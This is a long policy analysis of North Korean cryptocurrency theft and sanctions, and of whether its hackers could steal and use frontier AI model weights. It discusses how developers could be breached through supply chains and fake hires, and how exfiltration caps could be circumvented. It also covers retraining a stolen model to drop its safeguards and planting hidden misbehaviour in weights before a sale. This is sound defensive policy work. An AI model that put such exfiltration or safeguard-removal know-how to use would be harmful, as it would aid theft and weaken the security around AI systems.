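Existing sanctions could do more damage than the argument so far has assumed, because they are not fully enforced. North Korean IT workers are still in Russia and China years after the UN's deadline for sending them home, smugglers still deliver oil above the limit, and brokers still turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash. If every accusation led governments to enforce the existing rules more strictly, being named could add a large penalty without a new resolution.

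China can enforce sanctions strictly when it wants to. After North Korea's nuclear and missile tests in 2017, Chinese imports from the country fell by close to 90 per cent in a year. China could therefore put more pressure on North Korea now. But it tightened enforcement in 2017 because it feared a war next door, and the theft from Binance has created no such fear.

Even a severe trade penalty probably would not stop the hackers. In 2020 Kim Jong Un closed the border to keep out Covid-19, and trade with China fell by about 80 per cent. That was a heavier loss of trade than any government is likely to impose for hacking, and his regime survived it. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue in *Hard Target* (2017) that the regime can push the cost of sanctions onto ordinary people and protect its own priorities. According to the monitoring team, the regime turned to cryptocurrency theft around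 the time sanctions tightened, so harsher sanctions might even make it keener to steal.

### Pressure on the people who supply the cash

Redbord says in The Korea Times' *S. Korea should deepen work with US, Japan on sanctions against NK* (2026) that further sanctions can help "only if they go after the laundering infrastructure and not just the hackers". He wants pressure on the Chinese networks in particular. Sanctions don't stop a hack, he says, but they raise the cost of cashing out.

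The calculation supports him. If pressure on brokers raised the cost of laundering from 10 to 40 per cent, the expected gain would fall by $0.55 billion, more than North Korea earns from a year of recorded exports. Both percentages are assumptions, but they show why a risk premium on billions of dollars can matter more than a trade ban, since North Korea trades so little.

The best historical example is Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that the US Treasury named as a money-laundering concern in September 2005, using the same legal power it later used against Huione. Customers rushed to withdraw their savings, the authorities in Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere began turning North Korean clients away. North Korea stayed away from nuclear talks for about a year. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down its main reactor, but it didn't do so until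 after it got the money back that June. It had put up with much larger losses more quietly, so the threat to its access to banks evidently hurt. The pressure gave Washington something to bargain with, but North Korea still carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, while the accounts were frozen.

Cryptocurrency services may be harder to deter than banks. The Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because Lazarus had used it. In November 2024, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because nobody owned or controlled the mixer's core programs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The Binance thieves used Tornado Cash to pay for their rehearsals. Brokers who hand over cash are better targets because they have bank accounts and families, but most are in countries where American officials can't arrest them, and others can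 take over their business.

### Sony, 2014

The US response to the attack on Sony Pictures shows that naming a state can lead to action. The FBI accused North Korea on 19 December 2014, less than a month after the attack became public. President Barack Obama promised the same day to respond "proportionally". On 2 January 2015 he signed an order that allowed sanctions on any North Korean official or agency, and the Treasury immediately used it against three organisations and ten people.

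North Korea's internet connection also failed for several hours on 22 December. Many people suspected the United States, which never claimed responsibility. If it was responsible, the outage was a penalty that Russia couldn't veto, but cutting off a country where very few people have internet access doesn't achieve much.

The response looks weaker given that the United States had already sanctioned all three organisations, the Reconnaissance General Bureau and two arms dealers. Twenty-seven days after the order, the hackers sent their first job applications to Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. Email accounts link the two operations, so at least some of the people involved in the Sony attack seem to have moved straight on to targeting the bank.

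Obama acted quickly, but the penalty was small, so the episode is weak evidence that a larger one would have failed.

### How anyone could tell that a penalty had worked

Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the thefts it prevents are never attempted. North Korea may already be holding back from some operations for fear of the consequences, and outsiders would have no way to count them.

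The amount stolen each year is a poor measure of whether deterrence is working. TRM attributes $7.4 billion in thefts to North Korea in 2026, but without the Binance theft the figure is about $1 billion. If Binance's staff had caught the hackers in September, deterrence would have appeared to succeed that year, even though North Korea would have been just as willing to steal.

Counting attempts, such as the 57 others that Binance says it stopped in 2026, would be better. If attempts on several large exchanges fell by half after a new penalty, while the exchanges held as much money as before, the penalty would be a reasonable explanation. Researchers would still need to check that the hackers hadn't moved on to smaller companies or learned to hide their nationality. If the hackers suddenly took great trouble to look like someone else, that would be a sign that being named was now seriously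 hurting them.

Higher broker fees, or a North Korean demand in a future negotiation that Washington lift the measure, would show that pressure on laundering was working. North Korea made such a demand over the Macau accounts.

China is the closest thing to a case where this kind of pressure worked, and even that is disputed. In September 2015, after American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, at a time when Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption. American pressure may have contributed, since the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May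 2014. Even though China had hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly exports to the United States at stake, researchers couldn't say with confidence how much of the change was due to the threat of sanctions.

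## What North Korea could do with stolen AI weights

North Korea can spend stolen money on almost anything once a broker has turned it into cash. The weights of a frontier AI model (one of the most advanced) are a set of very large files with far fewer uses. The regime would gain from them only by running the model, selling a copy or threatening to publish it.

### The hardware for a trillion parameters

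The leading developers mostly keep the size of their models secret. One trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights, is a reasonable size to assume, though some models may be several times larger.

A model runs quickly only if its parameters fit into the memory of accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. At eight bits (one byte) each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. Allowing another 20 per cent for the working memory needed to handle text brings the total to 1,200 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of this size needs 15 of them.

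The table gives the same calculation for other levels of precision and for two older Nvidia chips. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | H100 (80 GB) | Tesla P100 (16 GB) | GeForce RTX 2070 (8 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,400 GB | 30 | 150 | 300 |
| 8 | 1,200 GB | 15 | 75 | 150 |
| 4 | 600 GB | 8 | 38 | 75 |

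H100s usually come in servers of eight, so two servers would be enough at eight bits. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $600,000, a tiny fraction of the $2.4 billion or more that the regime may keep from the Binance theft. They would use about 20 kilowatts, as much as eight electric kettles. They could easily serve the dozen or so hackers thought to make up TraderTraitor, though not a public chatbot.

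North Korea's power shortages matter much less for running a model than for training one, which can take many thousands of chips for months. Kim Sang-bae argues in a newspaper column, *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, that the country can't develop cutting-edge models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. In *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a study of the regime's cyber and AI strategy, 윤 (2025) found similar limits and blamed the data shortage on the country's closed computer network. A thief who copies finished weights avoids most of these problems because somebody else has already trained the model.

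### Graphics cards from 2018

The best public evidence about North Korea's chips comes from AI papers that scientists at its universities and academies published in international journals. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state research institute, studied papers published between 2023 and 2026. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports that the scientists had used the Tesla P100, the GeForce RTX 2070 and a Qualcomm smartphone processor, the Snapdragon 820. All three date from 2016 to 2018. American export controls prohibit their sale to North Korea, and INSS thinks they arrived second-hand or through other countries.

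An earlier INSS report also found a banned Nvidia card in North Korean research. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* calls it the "RTX 2700", probably a mistake for the RTX 2070.

The scientists used this equipment to recognise faces, imitate speech and track objects in video, tasks that need far less computing power than a frontier model does. Kim Min-jung concluded in the INSS analysis that North Korea has at least research-grade servers and consumer graphics cards, but not necessarily a large AI facility.

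Even the old chips could run a stolen model if North Korea had enough of them. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, or piece of a word. If a model uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters, the chips must read 50 gigabytes per token at eight bits. A P100 can read about 732 gigabytes a second. If 75 of them work in turn, the limit is about 15 tokens a second for one conversation, faster than most people read. The real speed would be lower, and the delay would slow down long hacking tasks. A model that uses all its parameters for every token would be too slow to be practical, since each token would take well over a second.

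Published papers are also a poor guide to what hardware the Reconnaissance General Bureau owns, because a spy agency with smuggled H100s would have no reason to let a university describe them in a journal. North Korean trading companies can smuggle banned electronics across the Chinese border with state approval, according to Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside the country. Two H100 servers are small enough to fit in a van. Nobody has published evidence that North Korea has such servers, but the possibility can't be confidently ruled out.

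North Korea presented its own chatbot in November 2026 (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*). The chatbot refuses social and political questions. Small chatbots can run on one ordinary graphics card, so outsiders can infer little about the country's hardware from the presentation.

### Renting chips abroad

The hackers could rent chips from a cloud company instead of bringing them to Pyongyang. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting sixteen H100s for a year costs about $420,000. North Korean IT workers already hold jobs under false identities, and the documents they use might also pass a cloud company's identity checks. Hyuk Kim, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, has urged cloud companies to vet their customers more carefully for this reason, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial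 intelligence and cloud services*.

The hackers could also steal computing time. Google reported in September 2026 that attackers were taking over other people's paid AI services and cloud accounts (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

Both methods would put the stolen weights on someone else's machines, where the owner might find the weights or switch off the machines. Stolen computing time is especially unreliable, because the victim would soon notice sixteen busy H100s on its bill. A small data centre in China, where the monitors have counted more than a thousand North Korean IT workers, would be safer. The lack of suitable hardware would probably hinder North Korea but not stop it. The hackers would also need software that fits the model, which they would have to write themselves if they copied only the weights.

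### What the hackers use AI for now

*Cyber threat actors* (OpenAI, February 2025) describes some of the earliest well-documented cases of suspected North Korean hackers using AI models. OpenAI banned accounts potentially linked to North Korean groups, including one related to APT38. The users had asked for help debugging code, writing phishing messages and guessing passwords for remote computers. OpenAI said its models either refused or offered nothing the users couldn't have found elsewhere. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about what the hackers could get from a model now.

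By October 2026 AI had become routine for North Korean hackers. On the day of the Binance theft, Microsoft published a study of eight North Korean groups, three of which used AI throughout their work, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026). One was Jade Sleet, Microsoft's name for the hackers the FBI calls TraderTraitor. Between 8 and 12 June they posed as recruiters for three fake companies. Microsoft attributed this speed to AI, though a team could perhaps have done the work by hand. Another group's output of more than 100 bait documents is harder to explain without AI, because the metadata showed that the hackers had made dozens of them within minutes.

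Microsoft called AI a "force multiplier" but said people still directed the operations, according to OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*. Two of the North Korean hacking groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had begun using ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in after a person sets the goal.

ARTEX shows that such tools can be fast but lack stealth. In one case, which Microsoft did not attribute to North Korea, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a company's protected store in five minutes. But ARTEX makes no attempt to hide, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said such tools "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The Binance thieves needed to stay unnoticed for weeks, so an easily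 detected tool could have ruined the theft.

AI seems to help weaker hackers most. A group that the security firm Expel attributes to North Korea used ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor to write malware. According to Infobae, the malware collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets in the first three months of 2026. The wallets held up to $12 million, though Expel couldn't confirm how much the hackers took. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, said AI lets less skilled workers run successful campaigns.

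### Kimsuky's private models

The closest precedent for North Korea using stolen weights comes from Kimsuky, a group in the Reconnaissance General Bureau that mainly spies. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky had installed three programs for running language models, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, on a server it used to control its attacks. Ollama had created a pair of key files that appear only when someone first starts the program, so the hackers had started it as well as downloaded it.

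The hackers had also set up a feature that lets a model search documents before answering. A spy could use this to find passwords in thousands of stolen files. Genians found no training data or newly trained models and concluded that the hackers were still learning to build existing models into their tools. The hackers had saved Korean blog posts for beginners on the subject.

According to the same server's logs, the hackers were still using ChatGPT and Cursor. One of them wrote a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus program, put it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. The private models evidently hadn't replaced the commercial ones, perhaps because the private ones weren't as good.

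Genians is the only source for these findings, and nobody has independently verified them, as The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* noted. The technical details are consistent with each other, but Genians doesn't identify the server's graphics card or the models the hackers ran, and programs like these often run small models on ordinary computers. The findings show that Kimsuky wants AI that no foreign company can monitor, but not that it could operate a trillion-parameter model.

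The regime also has expertise outside Kimsuky. *The Offline Turn*, by an anonymous analyst called cyberwarrior76, says that in early 2025 North Korea set up an AI institute, Research Center 227, under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, with about ninety specialists. That account relies mostly on the security firm DTEX and on Daily NK, and no public evidence connects the centre to a particular attack.

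### What a stolen frontier model would add

If the hackers ran a frontier model on their own machines, its developer could not read their requests or close their accounts. The model would still refuse many requests at first, because developers train their models not to help with crime. The hackers would have to retrain it to comply. Retraining takes far less computing power than building a model, but it goes beyond what Genians saw Kimsuky do.

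The simplest gain would be more attempts to break in. If AI let the hackers make 180 attempts a year instead of 60 on an exchange that stops 99 per cent of them, their chance of getting in at least once would rise from about 45 per cent to about 84 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because an exchange that catches one fake recruiter will look for others.

A stolen model could matter more if it found previously unknown software flaws. In all four of the big thefts, the hackers apparently had to deceive an insider to reach the money. If a model could break into a signing service directly, they would not need to trick an engineer, and training staff would protect exchanges much less.

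Stolen weights would help much less with spending the money, because a language model can't create more brokers willing to pay cash for stolen coins. *The Offline Turn*, which reviews reports up to August 2026, concludes that AI has made North Korea's operations faster and more numerous but hasn't given the country any ability it couldn't get otherwise. A frontier model without safeguards might change that, but the hackers have already stolen more than $6 billion in an evening without using one.

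### Russia and China as buyers

There is no public record of North Korea offering an AI model to another country, so everything about a sale is reasoning.

Russia is the more plausible buyer. None of the world's leading AI developers is Russian, and Russia already trades with North Korea in defiance of sanctions. It can also offer oil or military help instead of money. Russian engineers have already made North Korean missiles more accurate, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026).

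China has more accelerators than North Korea and could make fuller use of the weights, but it needs them less. Its companies publish some of the best open-weight models, and its government has skilled hackers who could attempt the same theft. A Chinese company caught using stolen weights might face lawsuits and lose customers abroad. The Chinese government might still want a copy for its intelligence agencies, or to study how an American rival's model behaves.

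Either buyer would want to test the model before paying, which North Korea could allow by letting it send the model questions without handing over the files. But the hackers might have altered the weights so that the model misbehaves in rare circumstances, and such changes can be very hard to find. The buyer would also risk North Korea selling the same files to someone else. Each copy costs almost nothing to make, so the regime could in principle be paid many times, but every sale would lower the price of the next.

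The price of stolen weights would fall quickly in any case. A buyer would pay mainly to have the model before an equally good one is available for free, and each month of bargaining would shorten that lead.

### Threatening to publish

The hackers could instead demand money from the developer in return for not publishing the weights. They have tried extortion before, with the WannaCry ransomware.

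A developer would have good reasons to refuse to pay a ransom. It could never confirm that the hackers had deleted every copy, so they could demand more money later. The Lazarus Group is under American sanctions, so an American company that paid it would probably be breaking the law. The developer could also release a better model and let the stolen one lose its value. Still, a company whose income depends on one model might lose billions if anyone could download it, and some ransomware victims have paid despite similar objections.

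The regime might demand something from Washington rather than from the company. If the model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, a threat to publish the weights would alarm governments that don't much care about a company's profits. But North Korea could publish them only once, and would then lose that leverage. Its nuclear weapons also already make other governments take its threats seriously.

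### The free alternative

Anyone can already download open-weight models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of these were about four months behind the frontier. That estimate is an average over many kinds of tasks, and the gap in hacking could be wider.

A stolen model needs the same sort of hardware as an open-weight model of the same size. North Korea therefore couldn't run a stolen trillion-parameter model unless it could already run open ones that large, and other people have often removed the safeguards from open models and published the results. ARTEX works with almost any model, including these altered ones, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). Stealing weights would therefore help North Korea only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best free one.

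### Accounts under false names

The hackers can also use frontier models by opening accounts under false names. The developer supplies the chips and the latest version of the model, and the hackers need no technical skill to keep it running. North Korea's IT workers have done this for years. According to Kim Sang-bae, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed in August 2025 that such workers were using commercial AI services to write code and disguise their identities.

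The security company Recorded Future similarly argues in *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* that North Korea needs only a 20 to 30 per cent gain in productivity, and could get it through the contractors and suppliers of AI companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) Its example is Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. A group of outsiders gained access on the day Anthropic announced this limited release. One of them worked for a contractor, and the group had guessed the model's web address from the names of earlier models.

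Recorded Future doesn't discuss stealing weights, but its argument implies that the regime could get most of the benefit without stealing them. The Mythos case supports this, because amateurs gained access to a restricted model without copying it. The large thefts that the regime's hackers carried out before they had any such access also support it.

The argument is weaker on how long such access would last. Anthropic could cut off the outsiders, whereas nobody can take back a copied file. A developer can also see what an account is asking for, and OpenAI's bans in 2025 show that this sometimes exposes the hackers. Losing a tool halfway through a break-in would bother them, even if being named by the FBI does not. Recorded Future also doesn't explain where its figure of 20 to 30 per cent comes from.

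Its figures are still useful for a rough estimate. Suppose the hackers would steal $2 billion a year without AI, about what Chainalysis counted for 2025. If a free model raised that by 20 per cent and a stolen one by 30 per cent, the stolen model would bring in $200 million a year more than the free one. If free models caught up after four months, the regime would gain an extra $67 million or so before any funds were frozen or fees paid. The expected gain from the Binance theft was at least $1 billion on cautious assumptions.

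The result changes if the stolen model is far better at hacking than anything North Korea can download or rent. If the model doubled the amount North Korea steals and free models took a year to catch up, the regime would take in an extra $1.6 billion. The models most likely to do that are the ones developers refuse to release because they are too good at breaking into computers. North Korea is least likely to get access to those models by signing up under a false name, so it would have the strongest reason to try to steal their weights.

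## Whether the same kind of raid would work against an AI developer

North Korea would most want the models that developers keep to themselves, so its hackers would have to break into a developer to get them. They have already done most of what such a break-in requires. AI developers employ engineers whom a fake recruiter can approach, rely on outside suppliers and use internal AI tools, as Binance did. In March 2026 malicious code from a North Korean operation ran inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, although the hackers don't seem to have been targeting OpenAI in particular.

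### Axios and Mastra

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code that they download from public registries. Anyone who takes control of a popular package can run code on the computers of everyone who installs it. The hackers reached Bybit through one supplier, Safe, but a malicious package can reach thousands of companies at once.

Axios is a package that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026 hackers put malicious code into two new versions of it, which stayed available for about three hours. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that hacks for money. Microsoft (2026) also blamed North Korean hackers, whom it calls Sapphire Sleet.

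An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate that proves a Mac app comes from OpenAI, which a thief could have used to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the certificate probably didn't leak, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached its intellectual property, which would include its models. OpenAI didn't name the attackers, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* linked the attack to North Korea.

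OpenAI responded by tightening its rules on new packages, partly by making its computers wait before installing new releases. Six weeks later, it disclosed another supplier attack in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen credentials from some of the company's internal code. The new settings would have blocked it, but OpenAI hadn't yet applied them to those devices. The company didn't say who was responsible, so the attack is evidence about OpenAI's defences but not about North Korea.

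The hackers' next target was Mastra, a set of free tools for building AI software. On 17 June, someone used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 140 of its packages. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet "with high confidence". Microsoft noticed the attack because a person with an anonymous email address had published the malicious version of the main package, while the project's automated system had published every earlier version.

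Microsoft also found that the hackers' malware checked each computer for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. This is the best clue to what they wanted, and it suggests they were after cryptocurrency even when they had reached people who build AI software. But the malware could also run any other command the hackers sent, and on some computers they installed a second backdoor and took control by hand.

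Sapphire Sleet is probably not the group that robbed Binance. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet's activity overlaps with that of CryptoCore, which the sanctions monitors list separately from TraderTraitor. The two groups work for the same agency, though, and could presumably pass access to each other.

The attacks continued after Mastra. In August hackers poisoned three packages for the Rust programming language, one of them present in roughly 75 per cent of the cloud systems that run Rust programs. The security firm Wiz linked the hackers' servers to the Axios and Mastra attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*. A November campaign reached more than 7,600 collections of code on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026). AI developers use these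 general programming tools too.

### Getting past the laptop

Experts who have studied AI developers' security expect break-ins of this kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of twenty specialists held by RAND, an American research organisation. The specialists judged that even amateurs could deceive staff, use exposed passwords or poison software packages. They were considering theft of research ideas rather than model weights, but most of the ways to break in are the same.

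The specialists also worried about developers' internal AI tools. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show an employee things they don't have permission to see. A hacker using that employee's account would see them too.

North Korea could also get someone hired at an AI developer. Recorded Future lists fraudulent hiring, misuse of contractors' access and attacks on suppliers as ways to reach a restricted model, and argues that no other state has as strong a motive to try all three. An IT worker hired remotely would start with a company laptop and a valid password.

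The hackers would still need to get the weights, and this is where the comparison with Binance starts to fail. Binance's signing service gave out only signatures, never its keys, but a signature was all the thieves needed. The servers that run an AI model similarly use the weights all day and send out only answers. A thief who controls what goes into those servers gets only answers, which a paying customer can also get. To steal the model, he has to copy the weights themselves. That is equivalent to taking Binance's keys, which the thieves apparently never managed to do.

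He could train another model to imitate the answers instead. That takes far more computing power than running a stolen model, and the imitation is usually worse.

### How long the copying takes

A transfer of a billion dollars in bitcoin is a message of a few hundred bytes. The trillion-parameter model assumed earlier takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and a thief would have to move all of it out of the developer's network.

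The thief can move 125 megabytes a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have. Copying the model at that rate takes about two hours and 13 minutes.

A developer can make copying the weights much slower by capping outgoing data, because the answers a model sends out are tiny compared with the model itself. Suppose two servers running one copy of the model produce 5,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 20 kilobytes a second. If the developer caps outgoing data at five times that rate, users won't notice, but copying a terabyte of weights through the same connection will take 116 days, and by then the best free models might have caught up.

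The cap also gives the developer more time to notice a theft. Without it, a thief copying at one gigabit a second would have 11 per cent of the file after 15 minutes, when Binance got its first alert. A model missing 89 per cent of its parameters is useless. With the cap, even a company that took six days to notice, as Sky Mavis did, would have lost only about 5 per cent.

Real systems are harder to protect than this example. A large developer runs many copies of a model, and if a hundred pairs of servers each have their own cap, together they can move the whole file in 28 hours without exceeding any of the caps. Developers also have good reasons to move weights in bulk, for example when they open a new data centre. Somebody with physical access could carry the file out on a drive. A cap set in software also does little to stop a hacker who can change the software.

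For that reason RAND (2024) recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at the second-highest of its five security levels. The experts it interviewed argued heatedly about this. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The example suggests both could be right about different systems. A limit barely interferes with servers that only answer questions, but researchers who work with the weights every day would find it a great nuisance.

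### No freeze for a copied file

| | Stealing coins | Stealing weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | A valid signature | The whole file |
| Time to take it | Seconds for each transfer | Hours to months |
| Value of a tenth of the loot | A tenth of the money | Almost nothing |
| Who can see it happen | Anyone who watches the blockchain | The developer, if its monitoring works |
| What can be done afterwards | Issuers can freeze some coins | Nobody can recall the copy |
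| What the victim still has | Whatever the thieves left | The model, but no longer sole control of it |

A developer therefore has a better chance than an exchange of stopping the theft before the last part of the file has gone, but a much worse chance of undoing it afterwards. Binance and its partners froze nearly half of what the thieves took. A developer that discovers a finished copy can change its passwords, warn governments and release a better model sooner, but it can't make the thief's copy stop working. Police might seize the servers that hold the copy if those servers are in a friendly country, though the thief may have other copies.

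RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. The leak came from someone with permission to use the model, not from a break-in, but Meta still could not get the weights back.

The developer may also never find out. Hackers would copy the weights and leave the originals in place, and no public ledger would record the copying. They could choose to keep the theft secret, which was not possible at Ronin, Bybit or Binance, where coins disappeared from the victim's account. They would have good reason to do so, because exchanges would prepare if they knew that North Korea had a powerful hacking model. The regime would have to reveal the theft only if it wanted to demand a ransom. A theft of weights might therefore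 look more like the spying on drone makers than the raid on Binance.

### Ten professionals or a hundred

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional criminal looking for easy targets |
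| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Cybercrime gang, or an employee with inside access |
| OC4 | One hundred, in several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group |
| OC5 | One thousand, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

OC stands for "operational capacity". Each category has a matching security level (SL), so a developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack but not an OC4 one. SL3 requires two independent layers of security around the weights, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible".

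TraderTraitor is best described as a small team with some of the advantages of OC4. It may have only a dozen or so members and spent about five months on Binance, which fits OC3 almost exactly. But it also has a state behind it, with protection from arrest, servers and false identities left over from earlier operations, and colleagues who can pose as recruiters. Money is not a constraint either, since a budget of $10 million is less than half of one per cent of what the regime may keep from the Binance theft. Pyongyang could probably mount a full OC4 operation if it cared enough about the target.

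The Binance money would cover the budget for an OC5 operation, but OC5 also requires a thousand people with techniques that nobody else has discovered, and such people take decades to train. The four large thefts don't show that North Korea has them, since the hackers mostly relied on fake jobs and careless permissions. But the thefts may understate what the hackers can do, because those methods were enough.

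The experts disagreed most about attackers at this end of the scale. Some told RAND that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What developers say they can stop

Anthropic gave one of the clearest public answers in May 2025, when it tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4. The new standard was meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies, most insiders and state hackers who target many organisations at once. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, for the reason the 116-day example illustrates.

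Other developers set similar limits that year. Elon Musk's company xAI said it aimed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor". Google DeepMind recommended levels from RAND's scale for the whole industry, between SL2 and SL4 depending on what a model could do, but this was not a claim about its own defences.

In its two statements on the 2026 supplier attacks, OpenAI discussed only those incidents and didn't say which attackers it could keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought in 2026 that most leading developers might already have the basic protections of the two lowest levels, at least for their research ideas. Developers can protect model weights better than ideas, because weights are stored on a limited number of servers while ideas are in employees' heads and messages.

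If TraderTraitor spent five months on Anthropic, as it did on Binance, that would be a state programme attacking a specific target, which is outside what the company promised in 2025 to withstand. The hackers might still fail, because Anthropic may be more secure than it promised or may have improved since. But nobody outside the company can check, and the company could be wrong about its own security, as Binance was when it believed it had dealt with the hackers in June.

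### Whether the penalty would stay small

The US government might take the theft of model weights more seriously than the theft of cryptocurrency. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, much as it controls weapons technology. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the rule shows that officials had begun to regard weights as a security asset.

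Taking the theft more seriously wouldn't by itself produce new sanctions, however. The Security Council would still face a Russian veto, and North Korea would still have very little trade to lose. Recorded Future wants the sanctions monitors to treat access to AI as a sanctions matter in its own right. That could help put pressure on cloud companies and Chinese data centres that rent chips to the regime, just as pressure on brokers makes laundering more expensive, but it would hardly change the consequences for Pyongyang itself.

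The United States would also have an option it lacks with bitcoin, because a stolen model has to run on physical servers, which American hackers could try to break into or disable. They would have to find the servers first, and other copies of the model might survive.

The penalty could also be smaller. Canceling the expected gain from a theft like Binance's would take a penalty of $1 billion or more. If the lower estimate is right and a stolen model is worth only $67 million more to the regime than a free one, losing one shipment of smuggled chips and a few accomplices abroad might be enough.

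China and Russia are harder to predict. China has tolerated the laundering of stolen coins, but it might object to a theft that gave the United States a reason to go after Chinese networks and data centres. It might equally ask for a copy of the stolen model. Russia would very probably want a copy too, and Kim Jong Un would find it hard to refuse because Russia supplies much of his oil. Sharing the model would give the regime a protector that also benefited from the theft, but the regime would lose exclusive use of the model.

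### Russia, Iran and China

North Korea is unusually indifferent to punishment, but other states could also attempt such a theft. The export figures below are approximate, and those for the other three countries are for 2024. The last column is based on the same penalty as the earlier comparison with a trading state, in which customers refuse to buy 2 per cent of a year's exports.

| | Sanctions already in force | Hardware for a stolen model | Yearly exports | 2 per cent of exports |
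|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Nearly complete, from the UN and individual states | Little known; old or smuggled chips | $0.47 billion | $9 million |
| Iran | Very heavy; the UN's returned in September 2025 | Limited, mostly bought through middlemen | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Russia | Heavy from Western states, none from the UN | Moderate, partly smuggled | $430 billion | $9 billion |
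| China | Mainly limits on advanced chips and on named companies | Very large, including its own chips | $3,600 billion | $72 billion |

China has by far the most to lose and the least need for a stolen model. But the threat of sanctions has to be believable, and because the Microsoft Exchange break-ins brought none, China may not expect to lose anywhere near $72 billion.

Iran resembles North Korea most closely in its isolation. But it still sells a lot of oil, mostly to China, and its opponents can threaten those sales. Iran's hackers are better known for sabotage and spying than for large thefts, and the country would have trouble getting enough chips to run a stolen model at scale.

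Russia may fit the pattern best. It needs a stolen model more than China does and has enough hardware to run one. Its intelligence services are among the most capable in the world, and it can veto any UN response. Western governments have already imposed most of the sanctions they can agree on. Russia could download free Chinese models instead, as North Korea can, but a state at war might value a few months' advantage in hacking highly. A state is more willing to be exposed when it has less left to lose, and Russia has moved closer to North Korea in this respect since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

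### Why the hackers might try, and why they might not bother

The best reason to expect a North Korean raid is that the regime may have no other way to get the models that are best at hacking. Its hackers have shown that they can work for months on one company, reach engineers with unusual access and get malicious code into AI developers' software. They have the money for the hardware to run a stolen model. Being named wouldn't stop them, and the largest developers have publicly promised only to withstand less capable attackers.

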